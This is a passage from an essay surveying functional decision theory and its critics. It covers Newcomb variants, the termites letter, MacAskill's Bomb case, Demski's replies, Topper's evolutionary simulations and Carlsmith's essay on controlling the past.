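The gym gives its discount to people who filled in a form, so merely being disposed to join does not earn it. The driver, however, responds to the disposition itself. The principle might therefore be defensible if it were limited to cases where other people respond to what one is disposed to do. But a causal decision theorist can still hold that the disposition to pay was worth having in the desert and that paying once in town wastes $1,000.

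### The transparent box

Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in its box if and only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. She sees the million. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Functional decision theorists leave the thousand behind. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent would take the $1,000 on seeing the other box empty, then

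one box on seeing the million: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

both boxes on seeing the million: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The predictor has to forecast what she would do *on seeing the box full*. If it simply forecast whether she would take one box, a contrary agent could make every forecast wrong by taking one box when the million was missing and both when it was there.

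Many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes here. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to framing, since we picture someone dying of thirst in one story and money left on a table in the other. They also suspect that we feel indebted to the driver for saving a life. They conclude that we should not rely much on either intuition and should leave the thousand. Someone else could accept the comparison and conclude that a purely selfish hitchhiker should keep the fare.

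The same reasoning leads functional decision theorists to resist some threats that have already been set in motion. Suppose a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim whose policy is to pay loses $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average. A functional decision theorist therefore refuses even when the program is running, although she knows that she is one of the few victims the blackmailer misjudged and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. Critics later built the Bomb case on this feature of the theory.

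### The termites letter

Someone who lets observed facts vary need not let everything vary, as a case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised in 2015 shows. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest and never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to ask her for $1,000. He tells her that he sent the letter because either she has no termites and will pay him, or she has termites and won't.

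An evidential decision theorist pays. Given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Now suppose that 10% of houses have termites, and compare a thousand homeowners who would pay with a thousand who would refuse:

| | Houses with termites | Letters received | Houses that receive a letter | Average loss |
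|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 100 | 900 | All free of termites | $100,900 |
| Would refuse | 100 | 100 | All infested | $100,000 |

Homeowners who would pay get letters that are good news, but their houses are infested just as often. They lose an extra $900 on average and gain nothing. Functional decision theorists refuse to pay, because the termites do not depend on anyone's decision procedure. In their graph, the logical node has an arrow to the predictor's forecast, and through it to whether he sends the letter, but no arrow to the termites. The probability of termites is 10% under either policy. (Levinstein and Soares, in their own calculation, charge the payer $1,000 even when no letter arrives, which makes paying look slightly worse still.)

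The letter is an effect of both the termites and the homeowner's disposition, as the wet pavement was of both the rain and the sprinkler. Once she has read it, her act is evidence about the termites even though neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the tickle defence does not help here, since an evidential decision theorist who knows herself perfectly will still pay. The exception is someone who gives paying a probability of zero and so never considers it.

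Causal decision theorists also refuse to pay, but they disagree with functional decision theorists about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose a homeowner with termites receives the letter and refuses. If she is a causal decision theorist, she thinks that had she paid, she would have received the same letter and still had termites, so the infallible predictor would have been wrong. If she is a functional decision theorist, she thinks that had her policy been to pay, she would have had termites and no letter. She therefore treats the letter in her hand as depending on her choice, but not the termites, which she has not yet looked for. For her, whatever depends on her decision procedure varies with her choice, even if it is past or she has already observed it.

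The same treatment also applies to Beth, the gum chewer who never noticed her craving, a case that timeless decision theory did not cover. Yudkowsky and Soares model someone with a lesion that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. She can't tell which tastes she has, so she doesn't know which of two decision functions she is running. Setting the output of either function leaves the probability of the lesion unchanged, so she smokes. They still call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers stop using it.

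In other cases, it is less clear what depends on the decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares discuss Andy Egan's example of a button that kills every psychopath. The agent wants to live in a world without psychopaths but is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Levinstein and Soares think that being a psychopath consists in being disposed to act in certain ways. On that view, whether she is one depends on the output of her decision procedure, even if she was born that way, and she should not press the button. They concede that psychopathy could instead be modelled as a condition that bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her behaviour directly, in which case she would hold it fixed, like the lesion. Someone must therefore decide which model is right before the theory can be applied to the button.

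### Choosing a rule and counting logical dependence

Functional decision theory makes two independent changes to causal decision theory. Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli separate them in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. A mechanised causal graph pairs each ordinary variable with a mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The act's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule has one arrow to the act and another to the forecast's mechanism. The decision rule replaces the vague "disposition" in earlier graphs.

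In this graph, the causal decision theorist still sets the act, while the functional decision theorist sets the rule. She also ignores her observations when she evaluates the rule, which decision theorists call *updatelessness*. She has to do both, because if she chose among rules but still took it as certain that the transparent box was full, the best rule would again be to take both boxes.

Her other change is to count logical dependence as well as physical dependence. This makes a difference in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, where the two players run the same source code on separate machines. Compiling that code is sure to produce the same decision rule on both.

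On a physical reading, setting your decision rule means changing the compiled program on your own machine. This doesn't affect the other machine, because the source code is a common cause of both rules and you have changed only one of its effects. Defecting is then better, as it was for the programmer who could rewrite one copy. On a logical reading, setting your decision rule means changing what this source code compiles into wherever it is compiled. Both players then make the same choice, so cooperating is better, as it was for the programmer writing the code for both.

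Neither player observes anything before choosing, so updatelessness makes no difference between the programs. In the transparent-box problem, by contrast, the logical reading makes no difference, because the forecast is a physical effect of the decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues combine the two changes with the familiar formulas to get six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent box | Identical programs |
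|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, choosing an act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Causal, choosing a rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Evidential, choosing an act | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Evidential, choosing a rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Logical, choosing an act | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Logical, choosing a rule (functional) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

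A causal decision theorist who chooses rules, and recognises only physical causes, will pay the driver in Parfit's problem because her rule helped to cause the expression he read. The surprising treatment of observed facts therefore does not depend on logical nodes. Barnett defends a rule-based causal theory of this kind, which avoids logically false suppositions. It also faces Spohn's difficulty, since the driver read the agent's face before she reached town. Barnett answers that an agent who chooses to take one box also chooses to have been the kind of agent who takes one box. A causal decision theorist who chooses acts rather than rules will deny this.

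Barnett hopes that such a theory will also recommend cooperating with a psychological twin. The theory would then need a single node for the rule that both twins follow. If each twin has her own rule, as the two machines do, a physical change to one does not change the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the termites letter to argue that evidential decision theorists respect too many correlations. But an evidential decision theorist who chooses rules rather than acts will refuse to pay. Before she takes the letter into account, her rule is no evidence about termites, and a rule of paying costs her $900 on average. One who chooses acts mistakenly pays because she conditions on the letter first. MacDermott and colleagues think the evidential theory that chooses rules is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to disagree only about problems that may not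 be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

Evidential and causal decision theory have an advantage over functional decision theory in that an agent can find out what she needs to know to apply them. An evidential decision theorist can watch similar agents and record their acts and payoffs. A causal decision theorist can in principle run an experiment that randomly assigns acts to such agents, or rules if she is choosing between rules, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignments. Functional decision theory can require her to know what would happen if a piece of source code compiled differently everywhere at once, and nobody has described an experiment that would reveal this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a method for discovering such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

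## Objections to functional decision theory and the replies, 2018–2026

Academic critics reject functional decision theory because it lacks an account of logical dependence and because of the advice it gives to people who can already see what the predictor did. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the missing account as work still to be done. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) presents objections he first raised while refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, added a counterexample that critics were still using in 2026.

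### The Bomb case

You must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she explained that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict your behaviour again.

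Causal and evidential decision theorists take Right and pay the $100. Functional decision theorists take Left. They reason that if their procedure output "Left" on finding a bomb there, the simulation would have done the same, and Left would almost certainly have been empty. As in the blackmail case, they compare policies as of before the prediction. Someone whose policy is to take Right on finding the bomb loses $100 nearly every time, while someone whose policy is to take Left loses nothing unless the predictor errs. If not burning is worth D dollars to her, the expected cost of taking Left is D divided by a trillion trillion, which is less than $100 if D is below $100 trillion trillion.

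MacAskill thinks functional decision theory violates one of the most basic constraints on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what utility each act has, she should choose the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need to calculate expected utilities, because she has no uncertainty to average over. Even if nobody is ever completely certain of an empirical fact, MacAskill argues, a very similar principle would cover agents who are nearly certain.

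In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, posted on 29 June, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives a variant in which the agent is awake only because of a prediction. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor that is 99.9% accurate wakes only those it predicts will, thirty years later, painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. According to the post, functional decision theorists who have been awake for thirty years should start cutting, even though it is already certain that they are awake.

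Abram Demski, who counts himself a defender of the theory, replied in comments on MacAskill's critique. He judges a policy by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has observed anything. By that standard, an agent who takes Left and burns is like a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and the loss doesn't show that the bet was bad. Demski adds that a decision problem should come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should rate agents by how they do under the whole procedure. In the Bomb case, the predictor's error rate supplies that procedure, and agents who would take Left hardly ever face a bomb.

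MacAskill had already objected to this standard. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that the standard would still have you order avocado, because it relies on your earlier probabilities. Demski replies, convincingly, that a policy can tell you to order whichever sandwich you turn out to like, and that this policy does better by your earlier probabilities than always ordering avocado. Choosing a policy in advance usually gives the same advice as learning from what you observe, but the advice differs when someone else has responded to what you would do after making that observation.

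The gambler is a weaker comparison because he can't withdraw his bet once the dice have fallen, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live. She is more like a gambler who can cancel a losing bet for a small fee. Demski could say that only people who would refuse to cancel get such good odds. That is true, but as with the hitchhiker, having a reason to be such a person before the prediction doesn't by itself give her a reason to act like one now.

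Another commenter pointed out that the story also leaves out what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left for free, like anyone else. In that case, the bomb is there because of a mistake unrelated to how the agent responds to bombs, so functional decision theorists take Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't be sure she is not the simulation. Even so, a purely selfish agent should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is the real person, and her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation. To prefer Left, she must care about the real person even if she is the simulation. Updateless theories build in this concern by assigning utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking anyone in them as "me".

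Bentham's Bulldog argues that he has no reason to doubt whether he is simulated, because we can stipulate that he is conscious and the simulation is not. But if he can detect that difference and reason from it, the simulation has received different information and might choose differently.

How much anyone could trust such a predictor also matters. Suppose that, before the prediction, the agent thought there was a one in a thousand chance that the predictor errs 1% of the time. A policy of taking Left would then carry about a one in 100,000 chance of burning. A functional decision theorist would pay the $100 if her life were worth more than about $10 million to her. MacAskill can stipulate that she has no such doubts, and then the theory does imply that she should burn. But this holds only for someone with almost unlimited trust in the predictor, and our intuitions about the case may not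 reflect that much trust.

### When two systems run the same computation

The predictor in the Bomb case runs a simulation, but predictors who do not run simulations raise a different problem. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. Functional decision theorists will apparently take both boxes in this case, as they do when the predictor looks only at eye colour. He thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, the theory recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate it.

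Demski accepts some of this, agreeing that a Newcomb problem for an evidential decision theorist need not be one for a functional decision theorist. He also suggests that there may be no sharp line between the two kinds of predictor. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they choose. If one of them imagines her procedure giving a different output, she should perhaps imagine the other readers choosing differently too, which would slightly change the statistics the predictor relies on.

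MacAskill replies that one-boxing usually attracts people because of the record of full and empty boxes, and that its appeal never came from the predictor's methods. This is a good point against anyone who uses the appeal of that record to support functional decision theory. It has less force against someone who arrived at the theory by considering identical programs, where the method of prediction is what matters.

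The dependence on method also makes the theory's advice change suddenly. Suppose a brain lesion both inclines people to take one box and, by some mindless process, causes money to appear in the opaque box. Functional decision theorists take both boxes, just as they would smoke in the smoking lesion case. Now suppose that someone inspects the lesion, works out that the agent will take one box and puts the money there. MacAskill expects functional decision theorists to take one box. He can then construct a series of cases between these two, in which the inspector understands less and less of what they are doing. At some point in the series, a tiny physical difference must change the advice from one-boxing to two-boxing.

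Demski was puzzled by the objection, because any rule that picks the best option will switch when one option overtakes another. Causal decision theorists also change their advice when a small physical difference changes which events cause which. But his comparison is not quite fair to MacAskill. Usually, when one option overtakes another, the two are almost equally good at that point, so the choice between them matters little. In MacAskill's series, one-boxing jumps from being $1,000 worse than two-boxing to hundreds of thousands of dollars better.

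An agent could smooth out the jump by being unsure where the line falls. Let c be her credence that the forecast depends on the output of her procedure, and let the predictor be 99% accurate. One-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing if the forecast depends on her output, and $1,000 less if it doesn't. The two options are equally good when c is about 0.1%, and the difference in their expected value changes gradually around that point. But this treatment assumes that there is a fact about whether the forecast depends on her procedure's output.

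MacAskill doubts that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. If the minus sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out each answer and then reverses its sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. If the foreigners use the minus sign for positive numbers, the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks that the machines are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody chooses to interpret it. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor's computer simulation of her.

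On a looser standard, any suitable mapping from physical states to computational states is enough for a system to count as running a computation, so a great many systems run a great many computations at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure. When she imagined the procedure giving a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy, although the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

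One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post replied that David Chalmers had already developed a promising account. Chalmers requires the causal organisation of a system's parts to match the structure of the computation, which excludes many accidental mappings. The reader suggested that, on this view, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. Demski adds that he needs facts about computation for other reasons. If suffering depends on which computations a brain carries out, someone has to be able to identify them. He concedes that the runaway mappings are a main obstacle and that a successful account should not allow them.

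MacAskill's calculator example therefore seems less damaging to functional decision theory than he supposed. Anyone who knows the convention can work out one display from the other, whether or not we call the algorithms identical. Near-copies are a harder problem because a predictor rarely runs the agent's exact procedure. Even with a perfect test for identity, we would still not know how the predictor's different procedure would behave if the agent's had a different output.

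### Supposing what cannot happen

Barnett objected that the agent's own procedure raises a similar difficulty, since anything follows from supposing that it has an output it cannot have. Schwarz adds that mathematicians accept this consequence. When they suppose that there is a largest prime, they reason from that supposition to a contradiction and then reject it.

Weakening the agent's logic to avoid this creates a problem about probability. While she considers the option she will not take, the agent is presumably still certain of elementary arithmetic, since she needs it to calculate her winnings. But elementary arithmetic entails that her procedure does not have the output she is supposing. She is therefore certain of some premises and also of something they rule out, which no ordinary assignment of probabilities allows. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless claimed support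 from a theorem by James Joyce that derives causal expected utility from constraints on preference and assumes that suppositions leave probabilities coherent.

It is also unclear what else an agent should treat as different when she imagines her procedure giving a different output. Suppose the procedure actually outputs "B" in one decision problem and "D" in another. When she imagines it outputting "A" in the first, may she still assume that it outputs "D" in the second? If not, she could choose an act in the first problem because of the benefits of a different act in the second.

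Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares need the agent to suppose something impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box in her present situation, which is consistent because some possible people are like that. This proposal is close to the rule-choosing versions of causal and evidential decision theory described earlier, and a causal version has the same trouble with identical programs on separate machines.

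He also rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's charge that causal decision theorists suppose impossible things. A causal decision theorist who considers taking one box can suppose that her procedure recommends it too and that the predictor has made a mistake. If the predictor is fallible, this supposition is not contradictory. It faces a problem only under determinism, as Elga's argument showed, and that problem concerns the past and the laws of nature rather than logic.

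Demski concedes that the lack of an account of these suppositions is a "grave difficulty", and that it would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it. He doubts that any can, because if the physical world is a mathematical structure, then supposing a different physical act means supposing different mathematics. Evidential decision theorists also face a version of the problem when the agent is a computer program that can prove what it is going to do. Another commenter replied that a physical system has a state that one can imagine changing, with well-defined results, whatever the system is ultimately made of. That reply seems right about causal decision theory, and it leaves functional decision theorists with a problem that their rivals don't have in the same form.

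Researchers have made some progress on explaining how an agent can reason about its own choice. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, drops the requirement that a reasoner be certain of everything her beliefs entail, so an agent can be uncertain about her own output without incoherence. Demski also describes a simplified theory built on the logic of provability. What a deterministic agent can prove determines which outcomes count as possible for each of its options, so the agent has well-defined alternatives to compare even though it will perform only one act.

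Neither result gives functional decision theorists quite what they want. Logical induction gives the probability of the predictor's output conditional on their own, which is an evidential relation. This is the basis of what is probably Bentham's Bulldog's best argument. If functional decision theorists use such probabilities to fill in the suppositions their theory is missing, they become evidential decision theorists who choose policies in advance. They will take one box even if the predictor looks only at a gene, as long as learning what their procedure recommends would be evidence about the gene. They may also give up smoking in the lesion case, which they had criticised evidential decision theorists for doing.

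He considers a repair that lets only the outputs of other algorithms vary with the agent's own. But we can add an algorithm to the lesion story. It checks whether the agent has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her abstaining is now evidence about that algorithm's output, so under the repaired theory she again gives up smoking. Functional decision theorists therefore need a relation between algorithms that is neither exact identity nor correlation, and nobody in this exchange has defined one.

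Some of them could accept the first option and call themselves updateless evidential decision theorists. MacDermott and colleagues observed that updateless evidential decision theory and functional decision theory seem to disagree only about problems that may be badly defined. Those who switched would therefore lose little of functional decision theory's advice, but they could no longer claim to distinguish the correlations that matter from those that do not.

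### The argument from wealth

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on how well functional decision theorists do. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime if they followed functional decision theory, but this is only one of several ways to measure success. If a causal and a functional decision theorist face the same full transparent box, the causal one leaves with $1,000 more. If the same blackmailer threatens both, the causal one avoids ruin by making a small payment, while the functional one refuses to pay and is ruined. Functional decision theorists do better when we also count how often each person faces each situation. Schwarz prefers to compare results across decision problems regardless of how they came about, but admits he can't prove that this test is better.

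Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the dilemma at hand. This excludes cases in which a tyrant tortures anyone who holds a particular theory. But a causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, since the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which she can't influence. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who *would* take both boxes if she faced Newcomb's problem, so causal decision theorists get the money. Defenders of functional decision theory can exclude his case because it rewards behaviour in a different dilemma, but the exclusion reflects their own view of what an agent should be held responsible for.

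Schwarz also has a case in which the theory seems to make its followers miserable. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that it would ruin his life, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed, and he thinks his father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 20 and never existing 0, and there is a 90% chance that his father followed the theory. If the theory recommends childlessness, he has only a 10% chance of existing, for an expected value of 10. If it recommends children, he exists and is miserable, which is worth 20. He therefore has children, while a causal decision theorist in his position stays childless and happy. A defender can correctly reply that the causal decision theorist's father must have reasoned differently, since a father who reasoned as his son does would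 have had no children, but this does not help a man who already exists.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, takes the argument from wealth more seriously, though he does not defend functional decision theory. Lewis had answered the argument by saying that the predictor reserves the riches for irrational people. Greene shows that this is false, because the predictor responds to what people will do, whether or not their reasons are good. A causal decision theorist who would feel terrible guilt about cheating her rescuer has good causal reasons to pay him and does so, and the rescuer, foreseeing this, picks her up. Someone who would irrationally keep the money is left in the desert.

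For the same reason, Greene rejects the suggestion that causal decision theorists suffer only because they cannot bind themselves. People who could bind themselves would escape the loss, but so would people charming enough to persuade the driver, and nobody would conclude that the driver leaves people behind because they lack charm.

Greene himself challenges the assumption that an agent should choose whatever is best at the time of decision. He uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, she put $1,000,000 in your bank account if she predicted that you would refuse. You may check your balance on your phone before you answer. Suppose the chance of the deposit is 90% if you are going to refuse and 10% if you are going to accept. On the Thursday before, a plan to refuse is worth $900,000 and a plan to accept is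 worth $101,000, so you should hope that you will refuse. By Monday, you should hope that you will accept, even though neither your aims nor your knowledge of what accepting would cause has changed.

Standard theories evaluate a choice only from Monday's point of view. Greene thinks that this favors the present without justification and puts rational agents at a disadvantage. He proposes that agents follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning, a rule he calls inceptive maximization. He calculates that value causally. On Thursday the deposit is still in the future, so a plan can help to cause it. His agents therefore reach many of the same verdicts as functional decision theorists without supposing that a computation has an impossible output. They still smoke in the lesion case, where nobody has predicted anything.

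A causal decision theorist can reply that Monday is privileged because it is the only day on which you can accept or refuse the money. Forming a good plan on Thursday may have been worthwhile, but on Monday you have to decide what to do with the offer. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Greene argues that even evidential decision theorists can't appeal to their riches, because their success does not carry over to other problems. For instance, they accept the $1,000 once they have checked their balance. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Newcomb's Problem*, the volume containing Greene's chapter, most contributors hold that rationality applies first to choices, while Greene explores the view that it applies first to the dispositions behind them.

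### An evolutionary test

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to settle the matter by simulation. In his first experiment, 10,000 programs play one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas against randomly chosen partners. Two players who cooperate get 7 each, and two who defect get 4 each. A lone defector gets 10 and its partner gets 1. A third of the programs always defect, as causal decision theorists would, a third always cooperate, and the rest follow functional decision theory. Before choosing, each player receives a signal of its partner's type that is right 90% of the time.

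The functional agents work out that they should cooperate when the signal indicates another functional agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation, the expected scores per game are:

| Type | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Functional decision theorist | 6.8 |
| Defector (causal decision theorist) | 6.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3.1 |

After each generation of 100 games, Topper copies 1% of the programs (favouring high scorers), removes 1% (favouring low scorers) and changes the type of 0.1% at random. Functional agents come to dominate. If signals are right 60% of the time or less, they never find cooperation worthwhile and spread no faster than the defectors, but at about 65% they eventually take over. They also win when causal agents greatly outnumber them at the start, as long as random changes of type continue.

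In Topper's second experiment, 3,000 agents faced the transparent boxes, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was 99% accurate. One-boxing on seeing both boxes full had an expected value of 9,910, and two-boxing 1,100, so functional agents quickly took over. When he drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, functional agents dominated in three of six runs. The lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%.

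In Topper's third experiment, agents guess a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. The population starts with equal numbers of random guessers, causal agents and functional agents. The causal agents guess 23.68 and the functional agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. But Topper had programmed the causal agents to leave one another out of their estimate of the average. He concedes that this makes them rather shallow, so the result is weak evidence about causal decision theory. Even with that handicap, they kept about 22% of the population.

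The first two experiments are sounder, but they confirm what Schwarz had already granted, that a disposition to cooperate benefits an agent when others can detect how she will behave and reward her for it. A program with the instruction "cooperate with anyone who seems to be your own type" would have spread just as well without any theory of rationality. Schwarz also notes that a causal decision theorist who cares about her twin's prison sentence will stay silent, and that one proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will resist blackmail. Evolution could therefore have produced cooperation by shaping what people want.

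Topper's results may be useful to engineers and parents, but they don't settle whether someone in front of two full transparent boxes should leave the smaller prize, because every agent who reaches that position does better by taking both.

### Does a choice control the past?

In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a one-boxer, argues that you can "control" events you have no causal interaction with, including past ones. His main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two deterministic copies of one program that receive the same inputs. If you are one copy and draw something on a whiteboard, the other draws the same thing on a whiteboard light-years away. Carlsmith finds this extremely strange, but he concludes from it that causal decision theory is false, though he is much less sure what should replace it.

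Nate Soares published notes on the essay in October 2022. He thought much of the strangeness comes from what Carlsmith takes "you" to refer to. You seem to be moving a distant hand by magic if you are one of the two bodies, but if you are the computation that both bodies carry out, you are present at both whiteboards, so it is no surprise that you write on both.

Soares's way of speaking removes the apparent magic but requires the agent to identify with a computation. A prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually cares about one body's sentence, and the fact that a computation has two bodies doesn't give her a reason to identify with it. Carlsmith's version needs no theory of personal identity, but it relies on the conditional "if I were to draw a cat, my copy would draw a cat", which a causal decision theorist will classify as back-tracking. The theorist agrees that the drawings will match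 but denies that the match is a reason to draw one thing rather than another, and calling the relation "control" does not settle that disagreement.

The word suits some cases better than others. Whatever you draw in Carlsmith's case, you will later find the same drawing on the other board, so in that respect you can use the connection much as you would use an ordinary cause. In the Bomb case, however, nobody who sees the bomb and takes Left will find the box empty. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post who accepts this family of theories still called it a bad idea to describe them as changing the past. In the Bomb case, that description wrongly suggests that the person who takes Left will be saved.

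### Choice or commitment

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions, with functional decision theorists describing which commitments are worth having and causal decision theorists describing which acts are worth doing. MacAskill proposes that we use causal decision theory to assess everything, including acts, rules and characters. We can then say that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she plays better if she follows rules of thumb than if she thinks only about checkmate. Functional decision theory might similarly be a good rule to live by without being the standard that makes an act rational. The title of a July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests a similar diagnosis.

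This reading fits Parfit's Hitchhiker well, since all sides think the hitchhiker should make a binding commitment to pay before leaving the desert. It also keeps the premise that the past is fixed, because the hitchhiker assesses the commitment before the driver makes a prediction.

The appeal to commitment fits less well when the agent had no chance to commit. Greene raises this problem for Edward McClennen, who held in 1990 that a rational agent carries out the plans she has resolved on. In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent hears about the prediction only after it has been made, so she has resolved on nothing, and under McClennen's rule she should take both boxes. In 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed instead that an agent should follow the strategy she would have chosen from her initial credences, whether or not she ever considered it. This covers the agent who had no warning. But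 a hypothetical commitment binds nobody, and a causal decision theorist can reasonably ask why she should give up $1,000, or in the Bomb case her life, because of a promise she never made.

Demski rejects the separation of acts from policies. He holds that the best policies should consist of the best acts, and that it counts against a theory if its followers would choose to replace it. He argues that causal decision theorists would often prefer to face later problems as functional decision theorists, while functional decision theorists would choose to stay as they are. But a causal decision theorist would adopt functional decision theory only for predictions based on her state after the change. A theory can also recommend that people stop following it without being false, as functional decision theory would if a tyrant burned its followers at the stake.

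Bentham's Bulldog insists that decision theories are about which choices are rational, and that how to program an AI is a separate question. He adds that almost every expert who has considered functional decision theory rejects it and that, by his count, no academic decision theorist accepts it. He had first counted one, Ben Levinstein, who defended the theory in print with Soares, but corrected himself on learning that Levinstein does not hold it. This is one blogger's count, and it matters less than his argument about correlation.

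His two main objections are that the theory has no content and that its advice is terrible. The first concerns predictors that use some method other than an exact simulation, where he thinks the theory gives no advice. The second relies on the Bomb case, where the predictor does run a simulation and the theory's advice is fairly clear. A defender therefore can't answer both with the same example. For the first, she has to define dependence between different algorithms, and for the second, she has to explain why someone who can see that a policy has failed should still follow it.

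Neither the charge about known facts nor the talk of commitment applies to Carlsmith's two copies, who have observed nothing about each other and need not have made any resolution. Each is deciding now, by the same steps as the other. If one of them asks what she should do, the causal decision theorist tells her to defect and the functional decision theorist tells her to cooperate, so they disagree about the choice itself.
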